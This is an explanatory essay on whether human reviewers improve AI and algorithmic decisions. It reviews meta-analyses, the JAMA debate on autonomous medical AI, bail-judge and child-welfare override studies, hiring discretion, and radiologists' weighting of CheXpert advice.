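Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people and an AI did a task together and how well each did alone. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose a method after seeing its results.

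To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. For the main comparison, they compared people and machines working together with whichever of the two did better alone. The average *g* was −0.23, a small loss for the combination. If scores follow a bell curve, the combination's average score would fall at about the 41st percentile of scores for the better of the two alone.

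| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of deciding between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
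| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

The result in the last row is the strongest evidence against leaving decisions to people alone. People working with an AI outperformed people working alone by a fairly large margin, although Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in favour of studies with this outcome. On accuracy, at least, the experiments provide a stronger case for keeping the machine than for removing the person.

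Combining people and AI looked more promising for creating content, such as text or images, than for choosing between options. The gain in creation tasks was not statistically significant, because it rested on only 34 effects, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that most creative work includes routine parts, which a person can leave to the AI while supplying the ideas. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person made the final choice. A veto over an automated decision is much closer to this arrangement than to dividing the work.

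Results differed most depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. One set of experiments shows this, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI of the same accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

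Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, a reviewer could improve on it in either one only if his catch rate was more than 2.7 times his false override rate. With the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. With the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 5% of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. This hypothesis is plausible, but the averages do not test it.

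The results varied widely between experiments. The researchers estimated that almost 98% of the variation was not due to sampling error, and much of it remains unexplained. The average is therefore a poor guide to what will happen in any particular bank or hospital. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, although many designers had expected it to help.

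Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants had little chance to learn. A typical study was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback. The average *g* was 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the others. Explanations seemed to matter here after all. With both explanations and feedback, *g* was 0.30, and with explanations alone it was −0.31.

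These differences are suggestive at best. The intervals for both positive figures include zero, and none of the experiments varied feedback alone. If feedback does help, it would help reviewers only in jobs that provide it. A radiologist may find out what a biopsy showed, but a loan officer gets no such feedback on refused loans. The experiments without feedback, which had less favorable results, may therefore be more realistic for loan officers.

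The experiments are also old by the standards of AI. The last of them appeared about seven months after language models became widely available to the public. Today's systems are far better, so AI alone now beats people at more tasks, and those are the kind of tasks where adding a person did the most harm. But a person can question a language model and ask it to try again, which was impossible with most earlier systems. Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that firms would be wrong to take the results as a reason to give up on collaboration, partly because of what generative AI can do.

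### Newer reviews and the argument over doctors

Most of the later evidence comes from medicine. According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review by Liu and colleagues of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone, or the better of the two. This is a milder finding than the losses in the earlier experiments, since the teams may have matched the AI. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* adds that clinicians generally did better with AI than without it, and that they did better when they considered its output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

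A larger survey, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, seems more favourable. Most of the 140 studies it covers, published up to October 2025, reported benefits from teams of people and AI. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a team that beats unaided doctors can count as a success even if the AI would have done better alone. The studies also mostly measured short-term performance on a task and rarely measured what happened to patients.

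A fierce argument began in August 2026 with an essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) reject the usual view that physicians aided by AI will provide the best care. They argue that language models already rival or outperform physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians who rely on it lose skills. They also argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two together, so physicians who try to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They think autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work, perhaps much of it, by 2030.

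Medical Economics describes three studies in which AI did better than physicians or standard care. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. Google's AMIE system outperformed physicians at taking histories in 159 simulated consultations. In a randomised trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under standard care.

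All three results compare AI with physicians, but none compares AI alone with a physician who can overrule it. The claim about physicians in the loop therefore depends largely on the 52 clinical studies and the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. Those show a strong tendency, which the essay presents as a nearly universal rule.

Emanuel told Southwick that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it will introduce more errors than they remove. The arithmetic supports him at that level of accuracy, because overrides would reduce errors only if a physician's catch rate were more than 999 times his false override rate. Probably no one without private information could manage that. But for a model that is right in 60% of cases, the ratio only has to exceed 1.5. The physicians in that comparison might have failed to reach even that ratio, since they rarely found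 the right diagnosis themselves. Still, the essay's strongest argument applies to an AI much more accurate than the ones in its evidence.

The essay includes substantial caveats. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, and a few recent studies still found physicians matching or beating AI, for example at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and in cases with atypical features. Language models also remain unpredictable under adversarial testing, and much of medicine is hands-on work. The cardiologist Eric Topol commented that the claim AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven" because the studies did not examine real-world medicine.

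In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji makes the more specific objection that better performance on measurable steps need not mean better health. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI adviser improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. This is a good reason for caution about AI in general, but the trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it doesn't support combining the two either.

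John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians "have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He has also said that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, but that "medicine is not a collection of tasks".

Three of the essay's four authors have financial interests in the subject. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI. His son Neal runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic that uses AI, and Vinod has invested in it too. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, a firm that invests in healthcare. It also objects that JAMA's press release called the essay, an opinion column, a peer-reviewed study. These financial interests are a reason to discount the authors' forecasts. The meta-analysis at the centre of their argument is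 less open to this objection, since Vaccaro and colleagues declare no competing interests.

Two months later, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that strengthened half of the essay's case. Its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, worked through simulated cases by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

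The physicians worked individually, without specialist colleagues, and did not use MAI-DxO in any of the reported comparisons. The study shows how far AI alone can surpass a physician alone, but it did not test whether a physician would improve or worsen the system's decisions. MAI-DxO missed 17% of the complex cases, and the scores don't show whether the physicians correctly diagnosed all, some or none of those. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital, but it will also compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

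### Whether a worse average is a reason to remove the person

For some jobs, the machine alone is the best choice. A travel website with a fake-review detector that is right 73% of the time should not pay people who are right 55% of the time to correct it, unless they have information that the detector lacks. Most of the experiments resemble this example, in that the person and the AI are given the same text or image, the cases are ordinary, and each mistake counts the same.

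Reviewers with a real veto often have private information, such as the loan officer's knowledge of a hospital stay, that participants in the experiments seldom have. Berger, Burton and colleagues cite a related criticism by Hullman and colleagues, that in some studies of AI advice even a perfectly rational participant lacked the means to identify the right answer. An organisation should therefore ask what information its reviewers have that the machine lacks. If they have none, or if the organisation can simply enter it into the system, the average result applies fairly directly.

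Most of the experiments also don't include anyone trying to get past the AI. The fake hotel reviews were meant to deceive readers, but presumably not that particular AI. A fraudster who can submit forged payslips repeatedly can keep trying until the system accepts one, so its accuracy on ordinary applicants reveals little about how well it would detect his forgeries. These experiments cannot show whether a person would do any better.

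Rare catastrophes are missing simply because each participant sees too few cases. A participant who sees 30 cases has about a 0.3% chance of meeting an error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, including one disastrous error that does as much harm as 1,000 ordinary ones. A reviewer adds a net 100 ordinary errors but has a 50% chance of stopping the disaster. On average, the reviewer prevents net harm equal to 400 ordinary errors, yet an experiment that measured accuracy over a few dozen cases would record only the added errors.

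That calculation depends on the reviewer having an even chance of stopping the disaster, which supporters of human review tend to assume. The students in Zurich were less likely to adjust advice with larger errors than advice with smaller ones, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. If the chance were below one in ten, the reviewer would do more harm than good.

Some differences between experiments and jobs could make human review worse at work than in the laboratory. Participants know they are being studied and work for about an hour, while a real reviewer may go through similar files for years and seldom find an error. An organisation may also keep a reviewer for reasons other than accuracy, such as accountability or dignity.

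Michelle Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work, and that they could find out by running randomised experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. Such experiments are a good way to study ordinary errors. But a hospital could not wait for enough cases of a disaster that happens once in 10,000 decisions, so it would have to plant errors or reason from what its reviewers can notice.

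An organisation can also divide the work between people and AI, rather than having people review everything or nothing. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the work in advance. Their average *g* was 0.22, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to tell whether dividing the work helps.

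## What happens when judges, caseworkers and managers overrule the machine

Bail judges, child welfare workers and hiring managers overrule software in real cases, and they often have information that the software lacks. Their decisions should be better evidence about human review than laboratory experiments are, but they are harder to interpret because an override often prevents the outcome that would have shown whether it was right.

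### The outcomes nobody sees

In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a newly arrested defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence. A defendant in jail can't do either, so a court can count how often judges overrode the score to release someone who then did one of these things, but not how often they overrode it to jail someone who would have done neither. This is the selective labels problem that the bank had with refused loans.

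Researchers can't reliably estimate how an algorithm would do on its own by looking only at the defendants whom judges released. Suppose two men have the same low score, but one of them threatened a witness during his arrest. The judge detains that man and releases the other. An estimate based on the released men with low scores would make the algorithm look better than it is, because the algorithm would have released both men. If judges tend to detain the wrong people, the estimate will make the algorithm look worse than it is.

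*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, shows how large the resulting uncertainty can be. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the detained defendants one assumes would have got into trouble, from none to all.

There are two good ways to get around the problem. One is to study courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random. The other is to show judges the score in only some cases, chosen at random.

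### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and recommends detention for the riskiest 16% or so of defendants. Between October 2016 and March 2020, the judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

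A judge may override the algorithm because she tolerates less risk, even if she agrees with it about who is dangerous. If she detains a great many people, there will be little misconduct among the few she releases, but that doesn't make her good at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

*effect of the judge's discretion = misconduct rate among those she released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released at her release rate*

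Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of those 80 commit misconduct. If the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, 11 would have committed misconduct. Her discretion has raised the misconduct rate from about 14% to 17.5%. This increase would be zero for a judge who released more or fewer defendants but kept the algorithm's ranking.

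The 80 with the lowest scores will include some people she detained, so the group's misconduct rate has to be estimated from other judges' cases. A duty rota assigns defendants to judges at random, so judges working comparable shifts see similar defendants. Some judges release almost everyone below a given score, and their records show nearly the full misconduct rate for that group. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for all defendants and 13.8% for those the algorithm would release. They repeated this at other cut-offs to cover every judge's release rate.

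On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the average rate. After adjusting individual judges' figures for chance, the researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure is the least certain, with a margin of error from about 40% to above 95%.

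The judges seem to have jailed the safer defendants on average, which makes the result about random release less surprising. Of the defendants they released, 15.9% got into trouble, whereas the researchers would expect 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained would have got into trouble. The 9% is very rough, because a change of one point in the 14.7% would move it by about six points.

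The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they might care more about violence than about missed court dates. Even when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The share was at least 74% however the researchers split the defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of charge.

A better reason for caution is that these judges had little chance to learn anything the algorithm didn't know. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. They rarely asked the defendant anything. The report did contain some information the algorithm lacked, including a description of the charges and any warnings from court staff. Judges who question defendants properly might make better decisions about when to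 overrule the algorithm, though they would also hear more irrelevant details that could influence them.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) used the second method in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county's tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores defendants on their age and criminal record. A formula then recommends either cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out, or release on a signature. In 1,891 first-arrest cases, the researchers randomized whether the judge saw the recommendation.

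To see how this gets round the missing outcomes, suppose the judge sees the recommendation in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and doesn't see it in another 1,000. In the first group, the judge gives signature release to 620 people who stay out of trouble, and in the second to 600. Because the cases were assigned at random, each group contained about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble on signature release. About 20 more of them must therefore have avoided cash bail because the judge saw the recommendation. That is true whether needless cash bail fell from 150 cases to 130 or from 100 to 80. The opposite mistake, releasing someone who is then arrested, is visible in the records.

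In the real trial, the judge departed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a larger effect on behaviour in another natural experiment with bail judges. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%, perhaps because it made leniency less risky for the judge.

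In the Dane County trial, the algorithm never decided cases alone, so the researchers could estimate only a range for how well its decisions would have turned out. The range was narrow enough to be useful because, in most disagreements, the judge had released someone for whom the algorithm recommended cash bail, and the researchers could see from the records what that person did next.

The algorithm alone would have imposed needless cash bail on substantially more people than the judge did, without clearly preventing more offences. The judge was clearly better overall if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, neither was clearly better. They also gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model far weaker than today's, and it too was harsher than the judge.

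Ben-Michael and colleagues describe these as interim results that illustrate their method, since they cover only about 40% of the trial's cases.

### How both results can be true

An algorithm beat most judges in one study and lost to a judge in the other. The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
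|---|---|---|
| Cases | 37,855 | 1,891, all first arrests |
| Who decided | 62 judges | "The same human judge", with and without the score |
| What chance determined | Which judge heard the case | Whether the judge saw the recommendation |
| Misconduct counted | Missed court date or new arrest | New arrest, in the main results |
| Algorithm's cut-off | Adjusted to each judge's release rate | Left as it was |

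The cut-off probably matters most. Angelova and colleagues adjusted it so that the algorithm was always exactly as lenient as the judge, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. In Dane County the algorithm kept its own strict cut-off, which counted against it. It might rank defendants as well as the judge does and still impose too much cash bail. If so, the county could fix much of the problem by changing the formula that turns scores into recommendations. If the ranking itself is poor, the county would need a better model.

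Ben-Michael and colleagues also don't say how many judges took part in the trial, which they describe as comparing the same judge with and without the score. If one judge or a handful made most of the decisions, the result depends heavily on how good they were. Someone who studied a single judge in the mid-Atlantic city would have had about a one in ten chance of picking one who beat the algorithm, and might then have concluded that judges in general do.

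So neither result settles whether judges should be able to overrule a risk score. A court that wants to know about its own judges has to run one of these tests on its own cases.

### Caseworkers and a faulty score

Even with random assignment, nobody can say for certain which of a bail algorithm's individual scores were wrong. But a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers scores they knew to be wrong. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, they have had a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later enter care or be the subject of another call. For some time, the system misread certain records as zero and displayed wrong scores as a result.

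De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the staff had seen. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced. The staff clearly used the tool. They still investigated about 45% of calls overall, but they investigated 71% of the calls that belonged in the highest risk category, up from 58% before the tool.

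They were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The county then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families in the first group, compared with 15% in the second, which suggests that they chose well which calls to investigate.

Staff were less good at noticing when a score was too high. The system flagged the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to overturn a flag. They overturned 43% of the mistaken flags and 34% of all flags, so they must have overturned less than 34% of the correct ones. But they were far from catching every mistake or leaving every correct flag alone. Overturning a correct flag wasn't always an error, because staff also had to consider things like recent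 investigations and what the caller had told them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that letting people contradict the machine reduced the harm from its errors. This seems right for errors of this kind, where the score differed from what the same model would have produced with correct data. Staff who looked up the correct records would have moved towards the corrected score even if they knew nothing that a working model didn't. The study is good evidence that people can catch a data fault, but not that they can improve on a model that is working properly, which most of the bail judges failed to do.

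### Overrides that change the outcome or the score

A parole officer's override is hard to judge as a prediction because it can change what the parolee does next. In Georgia, the system recommends one of three levels of supervision based on a risk score from 1 to 10, and officers can choose a different level. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 parolees whose scores were next to a cut-off between levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941. Those under stricter supervision were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested within three years, depending on which other factors the study controlled for. Lighter supervision made no significant difference, so it may have saved effort without reducing safety.

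The officers did not choose these people at random. Assamidanov and Powell (Powell works for the state agency that supervises the parolees) argue that the true benefit should be even larger, because officers are stricter with people they expect to reoffend. That is doubtful, because the parolees who received stricter supervision may have been less likely to be arrested anyway. They were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for drug and property offences, though more for violence. Even if the benefit is real, it may only mean that close supervision works. To show that officers know whom to supervise closely, a study would have to compare their choices with strict supervision for the same number of people chosen by the score.

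People also change scores before a judge sees them. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around US pretrial services, mostly supervisors and the officers who prepare risk assessments for the courts. In Virginia, an officer who formally overrides a recommendation has to justify the override in writing. But officers also influence the result by how they fill in the form, which may leave no trace. For example, the form counts people as employed if they work at least 20 hours a week, and one officer told Riley he didn't care whether they paid tax on the income, because he thought the question was about how they spent their time.

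In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers advised the judge to depart from the algorithm in about 8% of cases, nearly always in favour of detention. A judge who seems to overrule the algorithm may therefore be overruling a pretrial officer, or agreeing with one.

### Hiring managers who prefer their own candidate

Employers have selective labels too, since they never see how a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The firms mainly wanted people who would stay, because they paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days. The test increased the average time workers stayed by about 15%, according to *Testing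 versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, NBER's summary of an earlier version of the research.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Across 445 managers, those who made more exceptions when choosing from similar applicants hired people who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

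Some of the green applicants whom managers passed over got jobs at the same firms later, which provides some of the data on length of stay that is normally missing for passed-over applicants. Carrier Management (2015), a trade magazine, reported from the earlier version that these people stayed about 8% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. On a typical job of 99 days, that is about eight days.

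At the firms that measured output per hour, exceptions were not associated with higher output, which suggests that managers were not giving up some loyalty to get faster workers. A more serious objection to the study is that its data don't include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the researchers would have recorded an exception that the manager never chose to make. They tried to limit this problem, but they were still comparing managers whose differing habits had not been assigned at random.

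Retailers can test the power to override more directly than courts can, because they can run experiments and measure the effect in money. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, ran one at a retailer of car spare parts, where merchants might have information that its data-driven tool lacked. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where algorithms price most products and managers monitor the prices and can change them.

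### What predicts a good override

In the mid-Atlantic city, how often a judge overrode the algorithm did not predict whether the judge was skilled at overriding it. Years of experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor did not predict it either. The only characteristic that did was a background in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the skilled group.

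Angelova and colleagues included in that group every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so some of its members probably do worse. As a whole, the group lowered misconduct by 1.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while the other judges raised it by 3.5 points. The group also had smaller racial gaps in its release decisions.

Both groups used the information in the algorithm in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from that information alone. They estimated that if the judges had always decided as the model predicted, the two groups would have performed almost identically, and slightly worse than the algorithm. In reality, the skilled judges did better than these predicted decisions would have, and the others did worse. The difference between the groups therefore seems to come from how they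 used private information.

The less skilled judges were more reluctant to release defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release defendants whose reports contained a warning from court staff, though such warnings did predict misconduct well. In a survey of 28 of the judges on setting cash bail, the skilled ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and less to race.

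The less skilled judges also overreacted to news. When a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a killing, a rape or another serious violent crime, these judges' release rate in unrelated cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, even though they had usually played no part in that defendant's release. The drop mostly affected defendants whom the algorithm rated as low risk. Skilled judges showed no significant change. Across all the judges, the extra detentions did not detectably reduce misconduct among the people released.

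Some of the skilled judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They set cash bail less often and were more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, or supervision before trial. If those conditions keep people out of trouble, the judges were partly changing what defendants did, as the Georgia parole officers may have been. An algorithm that only recommends release or detention doesn't set conditions, so a court that automated the decision might lose this benefit unless someone still chose them.

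The hotline staff in Allegheny County had two advantages that any organisation could try to give its reviewers. They could look at the original records, which were correct even when the score wasn't, and they had learned to assess calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether people who start the job with the score in front of them would do as well. The tool didn't show which facts had gone into each score. Showing them might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records themselves.

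How well a judge's overrides have turned out in the past partly predicts how well later ones will. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier record predicted a misconduct rate one percentage point above the algorithm's, the judge's rate in the later half was, on average, 0.69 points above it. A court could use such records to decide which judges should be free to override the algorithm, but it would need a great deal of data. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge over more than three years, the researchers could not reliably tell which individual judges were better than the algorithm.

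## How reviewers weigh machine advice against their own judgement

The skilled bail judges saw the same risk scores as their colleagues but made better use of what else they knew. Combining a machine's answer with one's own evidence is a separate skill, and people who are good at lending or diagnosis can still be bad at it.

Probability theory provides a standard for weighing machine advice. Suppose a loan officer knows how reliable a machine's score is and how it relates to what he can see in the file. He shifts his view by the right amount if the score adds information and ignores it otherwise. The score may still mislead him about a particular applicant, but it can't make his decisions worse on average, because he could always have decided without it. Economists call such a person a Bayesian, after Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. So if advice makes real reviewers'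 decisions worse on average, they are either combining it wrongly with what they know or misjudging how good it is.

### Radiologists with a good adviser

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared 227 professional radiologists with this standard. The radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients of Stanford's hospital. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

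The experiment had a two-by-two design, and each radiologist worked under all four conditions: the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on more than 200,000 X-rays but was never given any patient's history, so the radiologists had information it lacked when they saw the history.

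Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had seen the patient's history. The experiment therefore could not detect mistakes that the specialists shared with the radiologists or the AI. The main results held up under several other definitions of a right answer.

CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It had an AUC of 0.85, which is the chance that it would give a higher probability to a random patient with an abnormality than to a random patient without one. A statistical formula that combined its probabilities with the radiologists' own had an AUC of 0.88, so the radiologists' probabilities contained useful information that was missing from CheXpert's.

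When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The AI's average effect was close to zero because it improved radiologists' accuracy in some cases and reduced it in others. Accuracy rose when the AI gave a near-zero probability that the patient had the abnormality, and fell when the probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure, but reduced it for those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong. A Bayesian with correct beliefs about the AI would not have lost accuracy in any of these groups.

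Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Unfamiliarity with the AI is also a weak explanation. The radiologists had read about its performance and studied its output for fifty example patients, and only 16% thought it was inaccurate.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a model that the economist David Grether developed in 1980:

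*log(odds after advice) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before advice)*

The odds here are the odds that the abnormality is present. The strength of the AI's evidence is the probability of its output if the abnormality is present divided by the probability if it is absent, both *given what the radiologist has already seen*. For a Bayesian, *b* and *d* both equal 1, so she multiplies her odds by the strength of the new evidence. The logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so that *b* and *d* can act as weights. If *b* is larger than *d*, she gives the AI too much weight relative to her own evidence, which is automation bias. If *b* is smaller, she gives it too little. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect", and it is a form of algorithm aversion.

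The weights were estimated by comparing what the same radiologist reported about the same patient with and without the AI. The best fit was 0.26 for *b*, the weight on the AI's evidence, and 0.88 for *d*, the weight on the radiologists' own evidence, so they gave the AI's evidence about 30% of the weight they gave their own.

Underweighting the advice cannot explain why it did harm. A radiologist who adjusts her judgement in the right direction, but not far enough, will sometimes fail to correct a wrong decision. But whenever she does change a decision, a Bayesian would have changed it too, so she is no worse off for having the advice.

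The harm came from treating the AI's output as independent evidence, when the reviewer and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an abnormality, which often shows up as a shadow.

| Patients | With the abnormality | Without it | Chance of having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Those with a shadow on the X-ray | 80 | 80 | 50% |
| Those to whom the AI gives 30% | 21 | 49 | 30% |
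| Those with a shadow to whom the AI gives 30% | 20 | 40 | 33% |

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on a scan and estimates a 50% chance of disease, then learns that the AI's estimate is 30%. She should lower hers to 33%, because the AI's estimate for patients with a shadow is usually higher than 30%, so the lower figure for this patient is reassuring.

If she treats the AI's figure as independent evidence, she will do the opposite. Thirty percent is well above the 10% for patients in general, so it looks like a second reason to suspect the abnormality. The odds are 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 9, or about 3.9 times as high, and multiplying her own even odds by 3.9 takes her to 79%. This counts the shadow twice, because it affected both her own estimate and the AI's.

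Underweighting the AI's advice reduces this mistake but doesn't correct it. With *b* at 0.26, the multiplier shrinks from 3.9 to 1.4, and she ends up at 59%. (The value of *d* makes no difference here, because the logarithm of even odds is zero.) If she gave the AI the same low weight but allowed for the overlap, she would go to 46%, which is a move in the right direction but smaller than it should be.

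The real radiologists behaved much like the one in the example. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, whereas a Bayesian would have lowered them. According to the model, ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's output increased the average error by about 4 percentage points. In the quarter of readings where the model predicted a clear benefit, it reduced the error by almost 10 points.

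The radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. This doesn't fit an explanation that Agarwal and colleagues also considered, that radiologists might revise their estimates only upwards for fear of being sued for a missed diagnosis. The model describes the radiologists' behaviour but not their reasoning. They may have been poor at combining probabilities, or combined them well but misunderstood how CheXpert works. A misunderstanding should be easier to fix. A radiologist could learn to ask what figure she would expect from the AI for a similar X-ray, and treat only the difference between that and its actual figure as new information.

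### Radiologist or AI, but rarely both

If people combine advice badly with their own judgement, it may be better not to show it to them. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest way to handle each case of suspected airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs. The AI could decide alone, or a radiologist could decide with or without seeing its output. They put the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 a patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

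When a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, but most of these without seeing the AI's output. A radiologist using the AI's output is rarely the best option. When the AI is confident, its output helps radiologists, but the AI alone does even better. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better without its output.

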